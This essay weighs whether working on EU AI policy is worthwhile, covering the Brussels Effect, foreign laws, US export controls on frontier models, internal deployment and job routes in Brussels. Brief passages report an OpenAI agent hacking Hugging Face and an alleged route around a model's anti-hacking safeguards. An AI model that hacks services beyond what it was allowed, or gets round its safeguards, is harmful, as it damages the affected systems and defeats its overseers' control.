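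The bans are even less informative. Siegmann and Anderljung expected little spread from the ban on social scoring because the draft covered only public authorities. The final Act extended it to private companies, which weakens their reason, but there is still no clear case of a company giving up social scoring abroad because of EU law. They thought the ban on manipulation might spread if it could force changes to social media recommendations, but whether it could remains unsettled.

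### What do companies say about the Act?

The broadest evidence on companies comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which collected data on 2,973 companies worldwide. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that 47% of those that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU.

The 47% is a share of only about 205 companies, or 7% of the sample. Of the 2,973 companies in the sample, 13% have a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those refer to the Act. About 96 of the companies that refer to it are outside the EU, and 35% of those, or around 34, are American. The Foundation calls the effect "not yet broad-based". The 47% also depends on where the companies in the sample are based. If most are outside the EU, then European companies are much more likely than others to cite the Act.

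Hajdari writes at the start of his article that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. Where the companies are based doesn't establish this because, as the article later explains, the Act applies to any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU or produce outputs that affect people there. An American software company with German customers may cite the Act because it has to obey it. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* treats this reach beyond the EU's borders as separate from other governments' choice to imitate the law. It is also separate from a de facto effect, which researchers could find only if they knew what these companies do for customers outside the EU.

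Companies can also cite the Act without coming close to complying with it. Only 12.4% of companies in the study require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the de facto effect to be strongest among large American technology companies. The study can't confirm the effect, but it does find attention to the Act among American technology companies. Information technology companies account for nearly 40% of the non-EU companies that cite the Act, and one in five American IT companies in the data cites it.

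### Have other governments copied it?

CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European policy, concludes that the Act has inspired few other laws. Its study found that Peru has two AI laws that echo the EU's, though analysts doubt that Peru has the means to enforce them. The only other countries it found drafting similar frameworks were Canada and Brazil. Privacy Laws & Business says Chile is also imitating the Act, and South Korea and Vietnam arguably are too.

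| Place | Law and status | Borrowing or parallel response? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Probable borrowing: special duties for "high-impact" uses |
| Vietnam | AI law passed in December 2025, with a start date of March 2026 | Probable borrowing: sorts systems by risk |
| Brazil | The Senate passed a bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house | Strong signs of borrowing: bans and a list of high-risk uses |
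| Canada | A bill on "high-impact" systems lapsed in January 2025 | Some borrowing, but no law |
| Japan | AI promotion law passed in May 2025, without penalties | Mostly its own approach |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law by the end of 2025 | Relies on existing regulators |
| China | Separate rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI since 2022 | Mostly parallel, and sometimes earlier than the EU |
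| California | Frontier AI law (SB 53), in force since January 2026 | Overlaps with the Code of Practice, but has local origins |
| New York | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, with a start date of January 2027 | Closer to California's law than to the EU's |

South Korea is probably the best evidence for the prediction that other governments would start from the EU's high-risk requirements. Its parliament passed its AI law a few months after the AI Act entered into force, and the uses it covers, such as hiring, lending and health care, overlap heavily with the EU's list. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. Companies that would redesign a product to avoid an EU fine might not do so to avoid a South Korean one.

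The 2022 report's predictions have fallen short most clearly in China. China has long borrowed from EU law, but it has continued to regulate particular technologies as they appear. Its rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft.

The American state laws look closest to the EU's requirements for advanced models. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The Code of Practice contains similar commitments, but the similarity is weak evidence of a Brussels Effect. California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in August 2024, which the governor vetoed before the first draft of the Code appeared. Both governments were responding to the same risks, and both could draw on frameworks that developers had already written. New York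 later brought its own law closer to California's, which is better evidence of a California Effect than of a Brussels Effect.

For someone considering EU work, the overlap reduces what EU rules add. A developer that has to publish a safety framework for California would have one even without the Code. The EU does have stronger tools, since it can evaluate models itself and fine a company 3% of its turnover, while California's penalties stop at $1 million per violation. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought the states might pass EU-like rules that then led to a federal law, but only part of this has happened.

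### Is the Brussels Effect weaker for AI?

Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford and former member of Hong Kong's legislature, argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mok, 2025) that the pull of the EU market, which helped spread EU rules on privacy and online services, is weaker in AI. The United States and China put competition first, and many countries want their own language models, their own AI companies and control over their own data. Some European governments and companies also think that the Act burdens start-ups too much. Mok wants the EU to stop relying on the pull of its market and pursue a "Brussels Agenda" of actively promoting its values and helping to set international standards.

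Mok's point about European doubts has held up well, since the Omnibus postponed the Act's largest set of duties within a year. The point about sovereignty seems weaker. A country that wants its own language model may still want a ready-made law, and South Korea borrowed from the EU despite having strong AI companies. Mok says little about what companies do with their products, so the essay is better evidence about the politics of copying EU law than about the de facto effect.

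Other critics accept that the Act's approach will spread but worry that a method designed for product safety may protect people's rights poorly. The EU's delay strengthens this objection, because governments that copied the high-risk requirements copied rules that no one had yet tried. South Korea's duties took effect almost two years before the EU's will, in December 2027. If South Korea's duties work badly, the EU can learn from them before then, which would be closer to the mutual learning that Crum expects than to the export of rules from Brussels.

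## Is EU work a good choice if the United States and China lead in AI?

Even if EU rules spread, someone worried about advanced AI might do more good working on American policy, since most of the leading developers are American. Nicolas's 2022 post listed arguments for and against EU work. Four of those against it are about who builds AI and who can control it, and some have held up much better than others.

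### The objections from 2022

The simplest objection to EU work is that the EU is not an AI superpower. Nicolas noted that only 10 of 74 known AGI projects were in the EU, and expected EU policy to lose influence if its influence depends on the EU's share of the industry. Europe still has no leading developer, and The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) points out that the AI Act will mostly regulate foreign companies. But the Act binds any company that sells in the EU, so OpenAI would have to answer the AI Office's questions even if Europe had no AI companies.

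Nicolas also thought that EU law would come too late if AGI arrived within about five years, since companies need time to comply and to change their research. The AI Act's history supports this, as the Commission proposed it more than five years before gaining the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 should therefore not count on getting a new EU law written. They could still help enforce the existing law, because an enforcement decision can affect a developer within months. In 2022 Nicolas's objection counted against most EU work on AI, but it now counts mainly against work on new legislation.

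The military objection is harder to answer. The EU has no equivalent of DARPA, the American defence research agency, and the AI Act exempts systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. If a secret government project builds the first AGI, EU rules will hardly matter. They will matter more if armed forces buy from companies that also sell to the public, because the Act still covers the commercial model. Even then, the EU has no say in the terms the military sets. Earlier in 2026, the US Secretary of War designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its software be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to CEPA.

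Finally, EU rules may slow American developers more than Chinese ones, since American companies earn more in Europe. This is a reason against EU work only if the rules slow research noticeably and a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. Nicolas thought this argument was strongest if alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, turns out to be easy. If alignment is hard, whoever builds advanced AI first may lose control of it, so slowing the leaders could be good.

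The race is close enough for a small delay to matter. The Next Web reported that in July 2026, developers using a blind coding leaderboard ranked Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, above leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. But risk assessments and incident reports cost little compared with training such a model, so the EU's current duties probably don't cause much delay. Kimi K3 poses a bigger problem because it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The AI Act's safety duties also apply to the most capable open models, but the AI Office cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

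### What if AI development becomes a race?

A forum writer who signs as MathiasKB argued that the Brussels Effect depends on how AI develops. MathiasKB (2022), in *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, compared two scenarios using Bradford's five conditions. In the slow one, private companies improve AI step by step, and all five conditions hold. In the fast one, governments and a few companies race for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, and three of them fail:

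| Condition | In a fast race | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Will to regulate | Holds | The EU still wants rules |
| Market size | Fails | Winning is worth more than European sales |
| Regulatory capacity | Fails | National governments block rules that hurt their interests, and the EU cannot restrain rival powers |
| Inelastic targets | Fails | Developers slowed by EU rules move away or lose to those that do |
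| Non-divisibility | Holds | Two versions still cost more than one |

Since MathiasKB treats all five conditions as necessary, the failure of any one would prevent a de facto effect. But the market-size condition matters most. A company that leaves the EU must still follow its rules if it wants European customers, so the "inelastic targets" condition fails only if European sales no longer matter to the company.

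The fast scenario combines rapid progress with a race for a decisive prize, but MathiasKB agreed in the comments that one can happen without the other. This is partly true in 2026. Progress is very fast, but the leading companies still depend on customers around the world, which gives them good reason to stay in Europe. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that when the US government made Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model in June, the company objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

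This could change quickly. A developer that believed its next model would give it a decisive lead might keep the model to itself and use it to build the one after, in which case it would have no European sales to lose.

### Washington's control over American models

The withdrawal of Fable 5 is the best evidence for the view that Washington matters more. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days with their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026).

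On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals, so it disabled the models for everyone. The government lifted the ban after several weeks. OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use new frontier models, though a White House official denied that it approves releases.

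The AI Office can also restrict or withdraw a model, but only in the EU, whereas the US government removed a model worldwide at once. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a sequence that starts with document requests, moves on to evaluations, and reaches market restrictions only in the most extreme cases.

Export controls also weaken the mechanism behind the Brussels Effect. If Washington forbids a company to sell in the EU, the company no longer has to decide whether to stay there, so EU rules give it no reason to change anything. Washington might also limit what the AI Office can inspect. The US framework for testing models was still unpublished in October, and according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), nobody outside knew whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

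But the episode also shows why EU rules might be useful. The US order responded to one alleged way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, and it left Anthropic with no duty to look for other dangers once the government lifted it. The AI Act requires developers to keep assessing several kinds of risk, including loss of control, regardless of who is US president. Congress has not passed a comparable law. After an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July, two members of the House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down models that cost $100 million or more to train.

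The US government has its own reasons to keep American AI on sale abroad. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) cites a technology industry source who said that fear of sudden cut-offs would make foreign customers less willing to commit to American products. If those customers turn to other suppliers, the EU will also lose some of its leverage over American developers.

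### American pressure on EU rules

The United States can also try to weaken the rules themselves. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered unfair to American technology companies. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. These disputes were mostly about online platforms, but the Commission would have to consider similar retaliation before fining an American AI developer.

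*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the Commission had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because of the economic and geopolitical harm that could follow if other countries did not do the same. So the Brussels Effect may influence how strictly the EU regulates in the first place, since European leaders have less reason to make rules strict if they doubt those rules will spread.

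The EU has not given in completely. Henna Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, said in the autumn that it would keep enforcing its rules and seeking an international agreement despite American opposition. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Uuk reports that the EU hopes this will make an agreement easier. The result could also make a federal AI law more likely, which would make working in Washington more valuable for people who can work there.

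### Do EU rules reach a model before anyone can buy it?

Developers use their best models themselves before they sell them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. This stage can be riskier than public use, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Companies often give their own staff versions that comply with any request, and may let a model change code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

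If a developer intends to sell a model, its EU duties start while the model is still in development. The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass $10^{25}$ training operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code of Practice's safety chapter also promise to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable.

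It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that this exemption ends once a company starts using a system internally, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The Act separately exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research, but Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly enough to exclude a model that helps develop the company's next product.

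This reading has two weak points. First, the Act applies the phrase "putting into service" to AI systems, but not directly to general-purpose models. Pistillo replies that a model counts as being on the market once a company builds it into a system that it puts into service. Second, because of the phrase "in the Union", a developer might avoid the Act by keeping a model and its outputs away from its European offices. That would be awkward for a company with researchers in Paris or Dublin, but probably not impossible.

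The European Commission takes a middle position in its *General FAQ*, where internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. But this guidance does not bind the Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act. Even if the Act applies, the AI Office may get little information about internal systems. Kwon and Casper found that developers must produce a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market, whereas for internal systems the main document is a more general safety framework. California's law is clearer, since it explicitly covers internal use and requires regular summaries of the risks.

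The objection about unreleased models is partly right, but it leaves useful work to do. An official who helped establish that the Act covers internal use could extend it to some of the most dangerous systems without a new law. It would also help if the Office could see those systems. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories. She warns that access alone would not be enough, because developers still largely decide what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing.

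### Reach and influence

Anyone comparing Brussels with Washington has to consider both how far a rule reaches and how likely they are to change it. If the EU has a share $s$ of the world market and the rule spreads to a fraction $q$ of the rest, its reach is

$$s + q(1-s)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the EU is 20% of the market and a rule spreads to a quarter of the remaining 80%. The rule then reaches 40% of the market, twice as much as it would without a Brussels Effect. But if a person is half as likely to improve this rule as one that stays in the EU, the expected value of working on either is the same. Their chances could easily be that much lower, because a rule that will affect companies worldwide attracts more lobbyists.

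The same calculation applies to choosing between Brussels and Washington. If an American rule would reach 80% of the market, EU work is better only for someone more than twice as likely to achieve an equally good change in Brussels as in Washington. Many Europeans would easily meet that condition, because most American federal jobs require US citizenship. An American with experience in Congress would probably have a better chance in Washington.

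The EU's market share can also be a bad measure of how much risk its rules could reduce. If three developers create most of the danger and all of them sell in the EU, a rule that changed how they train their models could reduce nearly all the risk from the models they release, even if the EU were only 20% of the market. But if the worst accidents happen inside the laboratory, a rule that exempts internal use would not prevent them, even if it spread worldwide.

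### Which jobs?

The most useful recent account of work inside the EU institutions is *More EAs should consider working for the EU* (2026), by several current and former Commission staff. ("EAs" are effective altruists, on whose forum the careers argument developed.) Like Langosco, the staff found that junior officials can have real influence, for example over which evaluations AI companies must run, but they say most Commission jobs have little impact. In their experience, being in the right unit at the right time matters much more than being senior. Outsiders find it hard to tell which unit that is, and the first one a person joins tends to shape the rest of their career.

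| Route | What someone could influence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Evaluations, requests to developers, the treatment of internal use | Few posts, and political leaders may block strong action |
| Rest of the Commission | Proposals for new laws | Slow, and most jobs matter little |
| Parliament | Amendments and scrutiny of the Commission | No direct power over developers |
| National governments | Council votes, national enforcement, export controls | Depends heavily on the country |
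| Standards bodies | What the high-risk requirements mean in practice | Less relevant to the most capable models |
| Think tanks | Ideas and evidence for officials | No power to decide |

For work on advanced AI, the AI Office looks like the best of these routes. Its officials can already use the powers that people elsewhere in Brussels are trying to obtain or protect. Its safety unit has only about 40 people, and Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

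Working with national governments may be the most underrated option. *Current paths to impact in EU AI policy* recommends working on Dutch export policy, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips. The Netherlands can use that policy to affect Chinese developers even if they don't want European customers. This influence doesn't depend on the Brussels Effect, so the work suits someone who finds the rest of the argument unconvincing.

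Getting into the Commission is difficult. AI Office posts generally require EU citizenship and a second EU language. The EU holds a general competition for permanent officials only about once every five years, and the one it opened in early 2026 has 1,490 places on its reserve list. The Commission staff estimate that an applicant has around a 5% chance of reaching the list, and then about a one in three chance of getting a job. The overall chance is therefore less than 2%, though strong candidates would do better. People can also enter through temporary contracts or the Commission's paid traineeship, which takes 700 to 1,000 people at a time, according to *EAs interested in EU policy*.

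Think tanks are more flexible. In autumn 2026, The Future Society was hiring for its European AI team, with Brussels preferred but remote work possible, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Governance Roles, European Team*. The Commission staff believe that working inside government often does more good than outside advocacy. They may be right, but people who chose to work at the Commission were likely to hold that view anyway.

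### Is the field still neglected?

In 2022, Nicolas estimated that about five full-time effective altruists worked on EU AI governance, so one more could make a large difference. That estimate is out of date. In 2026, Commission staff guessed that roughly two dozen effective altruists worked in the EU institutions across all causes, with only one or two in most areas.

AI seems to be an exception. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, written for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. This weakens one of the Commission staff's best arguments, that whoever would otherwise get the job probably has very different values. That is plausible in most units, but in the safety unit the runner-up may be just as worried about advanced AI, in which case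 the successful applicant adds only the difference in skill.

Newcomers also have more help. The Talos Network runs a fellowship in European AI policy and a mid-career programme in Brussels that pays €5,000 a month, with applications open until 6 December 2026. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists both under *AI Policy Leaders Programme*. More trained applicants will make the best jobs harder to get, but they could help a growing AI Office fill its posts.

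The movement's presence has become controversial. Bertuzzi describes a dispute in Brussels over whether enforcement should put catastrophic risks first or follow an older tradition of AI ethics based on human rights. The Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Nicolas warned in 2022 that policy work could politicise AI safety. The contacts that help an applicant enter the field could later make it harder to win the trust of colleagues or companies. Officials can reduce that risk by basing their demands on evidence that people outside the movement also accept, such as a developer's own incident reports.

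Someone who decides that AI work in Brussels was a mistake can still use much of what they learned. Commission officials can change policy areas, and the EU has large budgets for foreign aid and pandemic preparedness. In December 2025 it became the first major jurisdiction to propose compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, a measure that could make biological weapons harder to build. A European who already cares about several of these problems risks less by moving to Brussels than someone who would go only to work on the AI Act.
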